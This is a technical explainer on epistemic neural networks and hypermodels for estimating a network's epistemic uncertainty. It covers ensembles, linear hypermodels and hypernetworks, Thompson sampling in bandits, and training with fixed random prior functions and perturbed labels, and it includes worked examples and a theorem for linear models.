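# Epistemic neural networks and hypermodels: estimating what a large network does not know

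## Background: why a network needs to know what it does not know

Hypermodels and epistemic neural networks estimate how much of a neural network's uncertainty comes from a lack of data. An ordinary network takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a prediction. These methods add a second input, a random number or vector called the epistemic index. Each value of the index selects one plausible version of the network, and where the versions disagree, further data could still change the prediction. Such a set of versions usually comes from training many networks separately, which takes a lot of computation when each network is large. The newer methods aim to provide the same information with little more computation than a single network needs. Much of the work comes from a group around Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University and Ian Osband of Google DeepMind, who wanted it for systems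 that choose which data to collect next.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a network has to predict whether a randomly chosen person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish two situations that produce the same prediction. The drawing may be ambiguous, with half of all people seeing a rabbit and half a duck, in which case even a million more labels would not change the prediction. Or the drawing may be clear to people, but the network has had too few examples of its kind, in which case more training would move the prediction close to 0 or 1.

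The difference matters when somebody has to act on the prediction. Paying a person to label the drawing wastes money in the first situation but is worthwhile in the second. The figure of 0.5 alone isn't enough to decide whether to pay for the label. A joint prediction, which covers two people's answers together, would help because in the second situation the first answer determines the other.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcome that no amount of data would remove, as with the ambiguous drawing. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms to an older dispute about what probability means, in which *aleatoric* was associated with the stable frequency of an event and *epistemic* with a degree of belief. Machine learning long used a single notion of probability for both kinds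 of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) link the growing interest in the distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements.

The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of model and the features it receives. For example, if a network receives only blurred thumbnails, some disagreements among labels will remain however many thumbnails it sees, but sharper pictures might resolve them. This weakness is tolerable for the methods discussed here, which treat the inputs and the type of network as fixed and estimate what more data of the same sort would change.

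### The posterior, and why it is out of reach

Bayesian statistics has a standard answer to the question of what the data leave open. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Before any data arrive, one assigns a degree of belief to every possible setting of the parameters; this is the prior. Settings that fit the observed data well then gain weight and settings that fit badly lose it. The result is the posterior:

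p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ is a setting of the parameters, D the data, p(θ) the prior and p(D | θ) the probability of the data under that setting. The overall prediction is the average of every setting's prediction, weighted by the setting's posterior probability. The spread among these predictions is the epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For the ambiguous drawing, nearly all the weight is on settings that predict 0.5. For the unfamiliar one, about half the weight is on settings that confidently predict a rabbit and half on settings that confidently predict a duck.

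The denominator, p(D), is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible setting of the parameters. Two parameters with 100 possible values each give 10,000 combinations, which a computer can sum almost instantly. With a million such parameters, the number of combinations has about two million digits. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a search around one good setting misses the others. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used a sampling method that reaches the true posterior if it runs for long enough, and ran it on hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised chips.

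Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once a sampler has a good starting point, drawing samples takes about as long as the initial training, compared with 10 or 100 times as long with older methods and software. They concede that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters. They also list storing and reusing the samples among the neglected problems, which is serious for a large network because every sample is a complete set of parameters. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss sampling, but sampling the posterior of a very large network is not yet practical.

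### Ensembles and what they cost

The most popular substitute is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The literature calls each member a particle. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the recipe that most people now follow, which is to train several networks of the same design, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in the random starting values of their parameters and the random order of their training examples. An older approach trains each member on its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

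The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of its members' probabilities. Its disagreement is the sum of how far each member's prediction lies from that average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The disagreement is zero if five networks all give the rabbit 0.5, but large if some give it 0.99 and others 0.01, even though the average may again be close to 0.5.

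Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles on inputs far from the training data. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no digit is a right answer. The averaged predictions rightly became less confident as the ensemble grew. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network's top label was wrong in 22.2% of cases, compared with 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the improvement came from the first four added networks.

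Each of those additional networks takes as much computation and storage as the first, because it needs its own training run, its own stored copy and its own pass over every input at prediction time. Training the networks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) adds that ensembles need too much storage for devices with little memory, and that collecting predictions from every member can slow real-time applications significantly. Sharing parts of the network among members reduces these demands somewhat. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained ten small output "heads" on one common network to play Atari games, and their program ran only about 20% slower than the version with a single head. However, sharing the network made the heads less diverse.

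In practice, ensembles tend to have around ten particles. Osband and colleagues say that computation usually limits the number to ten or fewer, while Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, mention tens. A handful of networks can be enough for a good average but still give only a coarse picture of the range of possibilities. The ImageNet figures make around ten look like enough because they measure the accuracy of the average, not how well the ensemble covers that range.

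It is also uncertain how well an ensemble matches the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the gold standard among practical methods, though also as the one that needs the most computation. Sommer and Rügamer object that deep ensembles validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. In one of their comparisons, an ensemble needed 35 members to match a single run of a sampler and took longer, though the networks were tiny.

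Two widely used methods require less computation. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of one trained network at prediction time and estimates uncertainty from how much the outputs vary. It can remain confident on inputs unlike anything in training, however, and Osband and colleagues cite findings that it approximates the posterior very poorly. Variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent bell curve for each parameter, which doubles the number of parameters to train and restricts the shape of the approximation even when the posterior is complicated.

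### Learning by trial: bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

Uncertainty estimates are useful when a system must choose its own data. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several levers, or arms, each paying out with a fixed but unknown probability, and learns only about the arm they pull. The arms might be advertisements on a website, with a click as the payout. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. For each pull, it is the success rate of the best arm minus that of the chosen arm.

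*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be reduced to two arms. A player has won 600 of 1,000 pulls on arm A, a rate of 0.6, and two of five pulls on arm B, a rate of 0.4. A greedy player, who always takes the arm with the best estimate, will choose A and very probably keep choosing it forever, since another win or loss barely changes an estimate based on 1,000 pulls. But five pulls are too few to estimate B's rate accurately. If B's true rate is 0.7, the greedy player misses out on an average of 0.1 wins per pull, or 1,000 wins over the next 10,000 pulls.

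For a problem this small, the posterior is easy to compute. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the posterior for each arm is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates that depends on two counts. Both counts start at one, and each win adds one to the first while each loss adds one to the second. Arm A's counts are now 601 and 401, which give a narrow peak at 0.6. Arm B's counts are 3 and 4, which give a broad hump with a mean of about 0.43. Part of that hump lies above 0.6, and the probability that B is the better arm is about 0.18.

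Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. Before each pull, the player draws a success rate for each arm from its posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Arm B therefore gets the next pull with probability 0.18, the probability that it is the better arm. If 20 further pulls of B bring eight wins, that probability falls to about 0.02 and the player rarely chooses B, but if they bring 15 wins, the player soon chooses B most of the time.

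The common alternative is epsilon-greedy exploration. With a small probability, epsilon, the player picks an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise picks the one with the best estimate. With two arms and an epsilon of 10%, the arm that looks worse always has a 5% chance of being pulled, however much the player has learned. Now suppose there is a third arm, C, that has won 400 times in 1,000. C has practically no chance of being the best, so Thompson sampling picks it with a probability of about zero. Epsilon-greedy exploration tries C as often as B, so half of the trials that go to these two arms teach the player nothing useful. With a hundred arms like C, nearly all of the exploration would be useless. Dwaracherla and colleagues found in simulations that the gap between epsilon-greedy exploration and better methods widened as the number of actions grew.

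### What Thompson sampling asks of a neural network

In most applications, a network predicts each action's reward from the action's features, so what it learns about one advertisement also affects its predictions for similar ones. Thompson sampling then requires drawing a whole network from the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) replaces the posterior with an ensemble of models, initially drawn from the prior. At each step, the method picks one model at random, takes the action that is best under that model, observes the reward, and updates every model with the new observation plus random noise that keeps the models different from one another.

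The size of the ensemble now matters in a way that the accuracy of its average prediction does not show. Suppose that ten particles are drawn independently from the posterior over arms A and B, and that each has a 0.18 probability of ranking B above A. The chance that none of them does is 0.82 to the tenth power, or about 14%, so in about one case out of seven the ensemble ignores B, as the greedy player does. With 50 particles the chance is about one in 20,000. Simulations by Lu and Van Roy also favoured larger ensembles. On a bandit with 100 actions whose rewards came from a single artificial neuron, ten models beat the best-tuned epsilon-greedy method, and 50 reduced regret by orders of magnitude. On a slightly larger network, dropout seemed to do worse than epsilon-greedy exploration.

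Adding models to an ensemble does not help if they all agree for a bad reason. Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, describe a choice between two arms. One always pays 0.01, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.02, so it is twice as good on average. After one pull of each, the second arm has most likely paid nothing. If so, models that only resample the observed data will all estimate its value as zero, and the player will never try it again. The models therefore need to disagree before they see any data. In the paper's experiments, this disagreement came from artificial data that served as a prior.

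Some exploration methods need even more samples than Thompson sampling. Information-directed sampling, which chooses actions by weighing the expected loss of reward against the information gained, estimates both quantities from many sampled models at every decision, and Dwaracherla and colleagues judge an ensemble of tens of models too small for it. The samples must also be updated as data arrive. Russo and colleagues call an algorithm incremental if the computing time for each step stays fixed as observations accumulate. A method that reprocesses its whole history before every decision is not incremental, because each step takes longer than the last. Large networks lack a way to draw many distinct posterior samples with little computation and to keep those samples current through small updates.

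Osband and Van Roy proposed in 2015 that a set of networks trained on resampled and artificial data could replace the posterior in Thompson sampling. Bootstrapped DQN applied the idea to video games in 2016. Ensemble sampling followed in 2017, with a proof that, for a simple class of problems, the ensemble needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. In 2020 Dwaracherla and colleagues replaced the separate networks with a hypermodel, a function that maps an index to the parameters of a base network (the ordinary network whose uncertainty is being estimated). Epistemic neural networks, introduced in 2021, do not require each index to produce a full set of base-network parameters. This made possible the epinet, a small network added to an existing one. Later work has applied the approach to recommendation systems and to learning human preferences for language models.

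## Hypermodels: one function that generates many networks

A hypermodel is a function g that maps an index z to a complete set of parameters, θ = g(z), for a base network. Drawing z from a fixed reference distribution gives one plausible network, and drawing again gives another. Training changes only the parameters of g, with the goal of generating networks distributed roughly like the posterior.

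A straight line, y = wx + c, is a small enough base model to show how this works. Let the index be a single number from a standard Gaussian, and let g be

w = 2 + 0.5z
c = 1 − 0.5z

An index of 1 gives the line y = 2.5x + 0.5, and an index of −1 gives y = 1.5x + 1.5. Every line that this g can generate has the value 3 at x = 1. At x = 5 the prediction is 11 + 2z, which has a standard deviation of 2. This hypermodel would suit a data set with many points near x = 1 and none elsewhere, because its lines agree there and spread out elsewhere. They agree at x = 1 only because the intercept falls whenever the slope rises. If the slope and intercept varied by the same amounts but independently, the predictions at x = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

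### Ensembles, linear hypermodels and hypernetworks

An ensemble is a hypermodel whose index z is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position selects one of the ensemble's networks, called particles. If each column of a matrix ν holds one particle's parameters, then g(z) = νz returns the selected particle's column. The reference distribution selects each particle with equal probability. An ensemble of ten particles can produce at most ten different networks, however many times the index is sampled.

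A linear hypermodel has the form

g(z) = a + Bz

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The vector a has one entry for each parameter of the base network, and the matrix B has one row for each parameter and one column for each number in the index. In the example of the line, a is (2, 1) and B is the single column (0.5, −0.5). The generated parameters have mean a and covariance BBᵀ, so a suitable B can reproduce any Gaussian distribution over the parameters, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*. Practically every draw gives a new network.

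In the remaining form, g is itself a neural network, called a hypernetwork. It reduces to a linear hypermodel if it has no hidden layers. Hidden layers let it turn Gaussian noise into more complicated distributions of parameters, such as two separate clusters.

Ha, Dai and Le (2016) used one network to generate the weights of another in *HyperNetworks*, so that the second network's layers could share structure without being identical. They applied the idea to handwriting generation and translation. Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017) later adapted it to estimate uncertainty in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, feeding Gaussian noise into a hypernetwork to approximate the posterior. In one small test, they fitted the model y = abx to data from y = x plus noise. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 fit such data equally well, and the hypernetwork generated both. A single Gaussian over a and b has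 only one peak, so it cannot represent both settings as separate peaks.

Krueger and colleagues trained by variational inference, which requires the probability density of every generated set of parameters. To compute it, they needed an invertible hypernetwork, one whose input noise can be recovered from its output. Dwaracherla and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation. They train by gradient descent on data with added noise, which requires only samples from g and works for all three forms.

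### Counting the parameters

The number of trainable parameters in a hypermodel depends mainly on the size of B. A base network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output has 210 parameters in its first layer, 110 in its second and 11 in its last, for a total of 331. For this network, the different forms of hypermodel require the following numbers of trainable parameters.

| Form | Trainable parameters |
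|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 331 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3,310 |
| Ensemble of 300 | 99,300 |
| Linear, index of 30 numbers, unrestricted B | 10,261 |
| Linear, index of 331 numbers, unrestricted B | 109,892 |
| Hypernetwork, index of 30 numbers, one hidden layer of 50 units | 18,431 |
| Linear, one block of 10 index numbers per layer | 3,641 |
| Linear, one index number per parameter | 662 |
| Linear in the last layer only, index of 30 numbers | 661 |

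An unrestricted linear hypermodel with an index of 30 numbers takes as much storage as an ensemble of 31 networks, but it can generate an unlimited number of networks.

To represent every possible Gaussian over the parameters, the index needs as many numbers as the base network has parameters, and B grows with the square of that number. For a base network of a million parameters, B would have a trillion entries and fill about four terabytes at ordinary precision. Even with an index of only 30 numbers, the hypermodel would have 31 million parameters. Hypernetworks have the same problem because their last layer must produce every weight of the base network. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) describes designs that avoid this by generating the weights in chunks. Krueger and colleagues generated only one scaling factor for each unit of the base network and trained the remaining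 weights in the ordinary way. In the example, this would reduce the number of outputs from 331 to 21. On a small regression problem, their method gave results very similar to those of a hypernetwork that generated every weight.

For linear hypermodels, the usual remedy is to fix most entries of B at zero. One can divide the parameters into groups, for instance one per layer, and give each group its own segment of the index, so that B has non-zero entries only in blocks along its diagonal. With three blocks of 10 index numbers, the example needs 3,641 parameters instead of 10,261. But parameters in different blocks can no longer vary together. If the slope and the intercept of the line above were in separate blocks, the lines could not all meet at x = 1.

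At its extreme, this restriction gives every parameter its own index number, which makes all the parameters independent. Such a diagonal hypermodel has the same form as Bayes by Backprop, a widely used variational method. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested how much this independence hurts performance on a bandit whose rewards came from a small neural network. They gave the diagonal version a larger base network, with two hidden layers of 60 units, so that it had about as many trainable parameters as a linear hypermodel that let parameters vary together. The diagonal version still had higher regret, whether trained with their method or with that of Bayes by Backprop, so on this problem correlations between parameters helped more than a bigger network.

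### Restricting the index to the last layer

Another way to shrink B is to let only the last layer depend on the index. The hidden layers have ordinary parameters and turn the input x into a list of features, φ(x). The hypermodel generates the weights that combine those features into a prediction:

f(x, z) = φ(x) · (a + Bz)

B now needs rows only for the last layer. In the example, it has 11 rows instead of 331, and the total falls to 661. Prediction also takes much less computation, because one pass through the hidden layers can be reused for every index.

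Li and colleagues chose this design for a reinforcement-learning program, with an index of only four numbers. They argue that a hypermodel over the whole base network has too many parameters and is hard to optimise, and in their tests it had trouble with even fairly small versions of Deep Sea, a standard exploration problem. The size problem is even worse for language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a reward model of about nine billion parameters that confines the uncertainty to small networks on top. A hypermodel over the whole model, with an index of 30 numbers, would need about 279 billion parameters.

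The features may be wrong, and a last-layer hypermodel cannot represent uncertainty about them. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) examined this limitation in linearised networks, which approximate a trained network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. They compared networks with uncertainty in all parameters to networks with uncertainty in only the last layer, on regression, classification and language tasks. The last-layer versions estimated uncertainty about as well and needed much less computation and memory. A theoretical analysis of untrained networks found an advantage for the full version only when the data points far outnumbered the units in a layer. In experiments, this advantage disappeared after training.

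This is good evidence that the restriction does less harm than many researchers had assumed. It is not conclusive for hypermodels, because a hypermodel over a whole network can change the features in ways that a linear approximation leaves out.

### Two bandit experiments

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles with linear hypermodels on two kinds of bandit, using Thompson sampling with a newly drawn index for each action.

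In the simpler bandit, the arms are independent, so pulling one arm gives no information about the others. Each arm's average reward is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.25, every pull adds Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a run lasts 10,000 pulls. The linear hypermodel was diagonal, with a separate segment of the index for each arm. A method passed the test if its average regret per pull was below 0.01 times the square root of the number of arms, which is 0.1 for 100 arms.

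The researchers then searched for the settings that let each method pass with the least computation, averaging over 100 runs. They measured computation by multiplying four numbers: the training steps per pull, the indices drawn per step, the data points per step and the hypermodel parameters used for each index. With many arms, the ensemble needed about 50 to 100 times as much computation as the linear hypermodel.

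Part of the gap arises because small ensembles overlook good arms. An ensemble of 10 particles can rank at most 10 arms first at any moment, while a linear hypermodel can rank any arm first on some draw. But this bandit also suits the linear form unusually well, because its true posterior is a separate Gaussian for each arm. A diagonal linear hypermodel can match that posterior exactly, and a textbook formula gives it without any training. The factor of 50 to 100 therefore applies to a case where the designers knew the right shape of the posterior in advance, and should not be expected for neural networks in general.

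The other bandit requires generalising between actions. Each action is a list of 20 numbers, and a randomly generated neural network with two hidden layers of three units determines its average reward. Noise with variance 1 is added to every observation. The programs learned this function with the larger 331-parameter network from the example above, to which the researchers added a fixed random network as a prior function. They compared a linear hypermodel with an index of 30 numbers to ensembles of 10, 30, 100 and 300 particles.

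With 200 actions, the two methods had similar regret. With more actions, the linear hypermodel had much lower regret, even compared with larger ensembles. The ensemble of 300 did worse than the linear hypermodel despite having nearly ten times as many trainable parameters. Having too few members cannot be the whole explanation, because then the ensemble of 300 should have come closer to the linear hypermodel than the ensemble of 10 did. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the result surprising. They suspect it has to do with how reliably neural networks fit the data, a problem the linear hypermodel somehow avoids, but they did not test this explanation.

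In further runs with 500 random seeds, the researchers varied the index length from 3 to 30 numbers. Regret fell as the index grew, but beyond a certain length the improvement was marginal. Being able to use a shorter index matters for larger networks, where each additional index number adds a column to B.

On the neural-network bandit, both methods had lower regret when trained without added noise, although in theory that noise keeps the generated networks different from one another. The main comparison uses the runs without it. Dwaracherla and colleagues also varied the noise in the observations. Training without added noise was best when the observation noise had a standard deviation of 0 or 1, but some added noise helped at a standard deviation of 2. They suggest that gradient descent on random batches of data may supply enough randomness when observations are fairly clean.

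Low regret in this experiment is weak evidence that the hypermodel matched the posterior, because the program explored well with a training procedure that differs from the one the theory recommends. The fixed random network may also have provided much of the useful disagreement.

Later tests were less favourable to the linear form. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) measured how well several methods jointly predicted the labels of 10 inputs, on small artificial classification problems with two-dimensional inputs. The linear hypermodel had an error of 1.107, compared with 1.356 for a plain ensemble and 1.367 for a single network. An ensemble with prior functions did better still, at 1.015. The hypermodel's index had at most seven numbers, so it was at most eight times the size of its base network, while the ensembles tried had up to 100 networks. On this evidence, linear hypermodels seem a good choice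 when size is limited, but an ensemble with suitable prior functions can perform better where its larger size is acceptable.

### What a linear hypermodel can represent

A linear hypermodel can represent more than simple kinds of uncertainty, even though g(z) = a + Bz always produces Gaussian parameters. In the example of the unfamiliar drawing, let an output of 1 mean a confident "rabbit" and −1 a confident "duck". If the index changed only the final output, the predictions would follow a bell curve, with many values in between that no plausible version of the network would produce.

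The index can do more if it enters earlier, through the biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, two hidden units are enough:

output = max(0, 100z + 1) − max(0, 100z − 1) − 1

The two biases, 100z + 1 and 100z − 1, are linear in z, so a linear hypermodel can generate them. The output is exactly 1 when z is above 0.01 and exactly −1 when z is below −0.01. About 0.8% of draws fall in between.

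Dwaracherla and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that there are K possible inputs, and take any probability distribution over functions that assign a bounded number to each of them. For any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, however small, there is a ReLU network f and a linear hypermodel g, with an index of K standard Gaussian numbers, such that

P( |f(x) − f\*(x)| ≤ ε for every input x ) ≥ 1 − δ

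Here f is the network with generated parameters g(z), and f\* is a function drawn exactly from the chosen distribution using the same index.

In the proof, a function on K inputs is a list of K numbers, so a distribution over functions is a distribution over such lists. A theorem of Brenier guarantees a map H that turns an index z of K Gaussian numbers into a draw from that distribution. Some ReLU network approximates H as closely as required, except on a small share of draws. The base network's only input is x, so the index has to enter through its parameters. For each number in z, the base network has a hidden unit that gives x a weight of zero and has that number as its bias. The rest of the network computes the approximation of H(z) from these units and uses x to select the right entry in the list. All other parameters are constants, so the hypermodel only has to copy the index into the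 biases, which is a linear operation.

All the complexity thus moves from g into the base network. So a hypernetwork with hidden layers cannot represent a significantly wider range of distributions over functions than one without them, as long as the designer can choose the base network freely.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a base network of fixed size, such as the one with 331 parameters, because the proof builds a new network for each target distribution. The index must also contain one number for every possible input, which is manageable for a bandit with 200 actions but not for photographs, because there are too many possible ones. The successful experiments used much shorter indices than the proof requires, so the theorem cannot explain their success, which presumably depended on the smoothness of the functions being learned.

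A later result needs far fewer random numbers but proves something weaker. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proved that a sufficiently large network with n random biases before its last layer can match essentially any continuous distribution of an n-dimensional output, for every input in a bounded region. This covers infinitely many inputs, but only the distribution of the output at each input separately. It does not guarantee the right relation between outputs at different inputs, which a joint prediction requires. Sharma and colleagues also point out that networks with randomness only in the last layer generally lack this ability to match distributions, except in classification. In the two-unit example, the output has two separate values because the index passes through the ReLU units. A last-layer hypermodel adds the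 index after those units, so it can produce only a bell curve at any given input.

Neither theorem shows that training will find a suitable set of parameters. Gradient descent starts from small random values, and there is no particular reason to expect it to arrive at the construction in the proof, with its steep steps and exact copies of the index. Hypernetworks might also be easier to train or generalise better from limited data, advantages that would not show up in a theorem about representation. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary networks, where a single hidden layer can represent essentially any function but deeper networks often learn better. The two bandit comparisons did not include a hypernetwork with hidden layers, so they leave that question open.

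## Training: how fixed random priors and noisy targets produce useful disagreement

A hypermodel is useful only if training makes its versions agree where there are data and lets them differ elsewhere. The training loss compares one prediction with one label at a time, and nothing in it rewards disagreement. If the training problem is the same for every index and has a single best solution, training will bring every index to that solution. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove this for regularised linear regression, where ensemble members that differ only in their starting values become identical.

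Training can keep the simple loss and still make the network's versions disagree by giving each index a slightly different problem. One method adds a fixed random function to the network's output, and another shifts each label by a fixed random amount. The differences between the problems matter less as data accumulate.

### A function that training never changes

A prior function is a random function, typically a small network with random weights, that stays as it was at the start. The full model is the sum

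f(x, z) = L(x, z) + α p(x, z)

where L is the learned part, p the prior function and α a number called the prior scale. Training adjusts L so that the sum fits the labels.

Suppose the label at some input is 0.3. Under one index, the prior function is 0.8 there, so L has to learn −0.5. Under another index, the prior function is −1.2, so L has to learn 1.5. Both versions then predict 0.3. Far from the data, no labels force L to cancel the prior function, so the versions keep much of their original disagreement.

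Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) introduced this construction for ensembles in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, giving each particle its own prior function. The prior scale sets how uncertain the model is before it sees any data. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses an ensemble of 100 such networks and treats a higher prior scale as a belief in greater uncertainty.

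Ordinary starting weights are small, so varying them produces only a little disagreement. In their work on hypermodels, Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that a widely spread prior would need large starting weights, from which gradient descent trains too slowly to be practical. Adding a separate prior function lets L start near zero while the sum of the two starts as a draw from the prior.

### Shifting the labels

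With a prior function alone, every version fits the same noisy labels and so makes the same errors. To represent the uncertainty that comes from noise, each version needs to train on a different set of labels that the noise could have produced.

For each data point, the training program draws a random vector c of length 1, with as many entries as the index, and stores it with the point. Under index z, the target is then

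y + σ c·z

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels. Because c has length 1 and z is standard Gaussian, c·z is a standard Gaussian number. Each index therefore shifts each label by an amount typical of the noise, and always by the same amount.

The program must store c because, if it drew a new vector at every step, the shifts would average out and every version would move towards the original label.

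In classification, a number can't be added to a label such as "rabbit", so the stored vector c can instead determine which versions train on a data point. Osband and colleagues describe a rule in which the version with index z trains on the point only if c·z exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, each version trains on about half the data, and different versions train on different halves. This is a form of bootstrapping, a statistical method that refits a model to random variations of its data.

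### The perturbed loss and one training step

For numerical labels and N data points, the two devices give the loss

ℒ(θ) = E_z [ Σᵢ ( yᵢ + σ cᵢ·z − f(xᵢ, z) )² ] + λ‖θ‖²

Here E_z is an average over the reference distribution, and θ contains the parameters of the learned part. The last term penalises large parameters, so the learned part moves away from zero only as far as needed to fit the data. In a linear model with prior variance σ₀², the right value of λ is σ²/σ₀².

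Nobody has to compute the average over z exactly. One step of stochastic gradient descent works as follows:

1. Sample n stored data points (x, y, c).
2. Sample m indices from the reference distribution.
3. Compute the loss on every pair of a sampled point and a sampled index:

   ℒ̃(θ) = (N / nm) Σ_z Σ_(x,y,c) ( y + σ c·z − f(x, z) )² + λ‖θ‖²

4. Update the parameters with step size h:

   θ ← θ − (h/N) ∇ℒ̃(θ)

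Osband and colleagues used 100 data points and eight indices per step on small test problems, so each step required 800 predictions. This number does not depend on how many observations the program has stored. When a new observation arrives, the program draws one vector c, stores it with the observation and continues training from the current parameters, so the method is incremental in the sense defined earlier. The stored data still grow unless the program discards old observations, and the versions will be out of date if the program takes too few steps per observation.

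### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one unknown number, ν, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The data are four observations at x = 1, y₁ to y₄, each equal to ν plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior and each observation contribute one unit of weight, five in total, so the exact posterior has mean (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/5 and variance 1/5.

In the perturbed problem, each observation has its own random unit vector, c₁ to c₄, and the prior function is p·z, where p is another random unit vector. For a given index, training minimises

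(f − p·z)² + Σᵢ (f − yᵢ − cᵢ·z)²

which is a sum of five squares. The best f is the average of the five targets:

f(z) = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/5 + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + p)·z / 5

The first part is the exact posterior mean. The second part varies with z, and its variance is the squared length of the sum of the five vectors, divided by 25. If the vectors were at right angles to one another, the squared length would be 5 and the variance exactly 1/5.

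Random vectors are only approximately at right angles. In D dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. Five vectors form ten pairs, so the squared length of their sum is 5 plus twice the sum of the ten inner products. The method's variance is correct on average, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation √40/(25√D), or about 0.25/√D.

| Index dimension | Typical inner product | Typical error in the variance | Typical range of the variance |
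|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.089 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.046 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.19 to 0.21 |

With eight dimensions, the variance can easily be wrong by almost half. With 30, it is typically wrong by about a quarter, which may be good enough for exploration. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many dimensions. More data barely change the relative error, which stays below √(2/D) for any number of observations.

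An ensemble of 31 separately perturbed models would estimate this variance about as accurately as a 30-dimensional Gaussian index, so the index has no real advantage in this respect.

The example also shows what the shifted labels and the prior function each contribute. Without the shifted labels, only p varies with the index, and the variance is 1/25, or 0.04, which is five times too small. Without the prior function, the variance at x = 1 is about 4/25, or 0.16, which is close to the correct value. But at an input that shares nothing with the observed one, every version would predict exactly zero, which would wrongly imply that there is no uncertainty.

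To include a fifth observation, we only need to multiply the current average vector by 5, add c₅ and divide by 6. The variance is then about 1/6, as it should be. Li and colleagues derive the same kind of running average for a table of states and actions. Dropout has no such mechanism. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that its spread does not change if every data point appears many times over, so the spread is the same for four observations as for four thousand identical ones.

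### The theorem for linear models

The example is a special case of a theorem about linear models with Gaussian noise. An earlier result, also from Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, covers one sample at a time. If you draw a parameter vector from the prior, add independent Gaussian noise to every label, and fit a correction to the prior draw with the right penalty, you get an exact draw from the posterior. Statisticians use the same method outside reinforcement learning. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) calls it "randomize-then-optimize" and also notes that it is exact in the linear-Gaussian case.

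That recipe needs new noise and a new fit for each sample. The theorem of Osband and colleagues, in their paper on epistemic neural networks, concerns a single model that serves every index. The data follow y = ν·x + noise, with noise variance σ² and a Gaussian prior for ν with mean 0 and variance σ₀² in every direction. The model is

f(x, z) = ζ·x + z·(ηx) + σ₀ z·(Px)

where training adjusts the vector ζ and the matrix η. The columns of the fixed matrix P are random unit vectors. If training finds the exact minimum of the perturbed loss, then, as the dimension of the index grows, the distribution of the function f(·, z) over random z converges to the posterior distribution of the true function.

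The proof follows the worked example. The loss is quadratic with a single minimum, so ordinary algebra gives the solution. The fitted ζ equals the posterior mean for an index of any dimension. The part that varies with the index is z·(Mx), with

M = ( Σᵢ cᵢxᵢᵀ/σ + P/σ₀ ) S

where S is the exact posterior covariance. The model's covariance is MᵀM. Multiplying this out gives terms in which a random vector meets itself, with inner product 1, and terms in which it meets a different one. The terms of the first kind add up to S. The others contain products such as cᵢ·cⱼ, which approach zero as the dimension grows.

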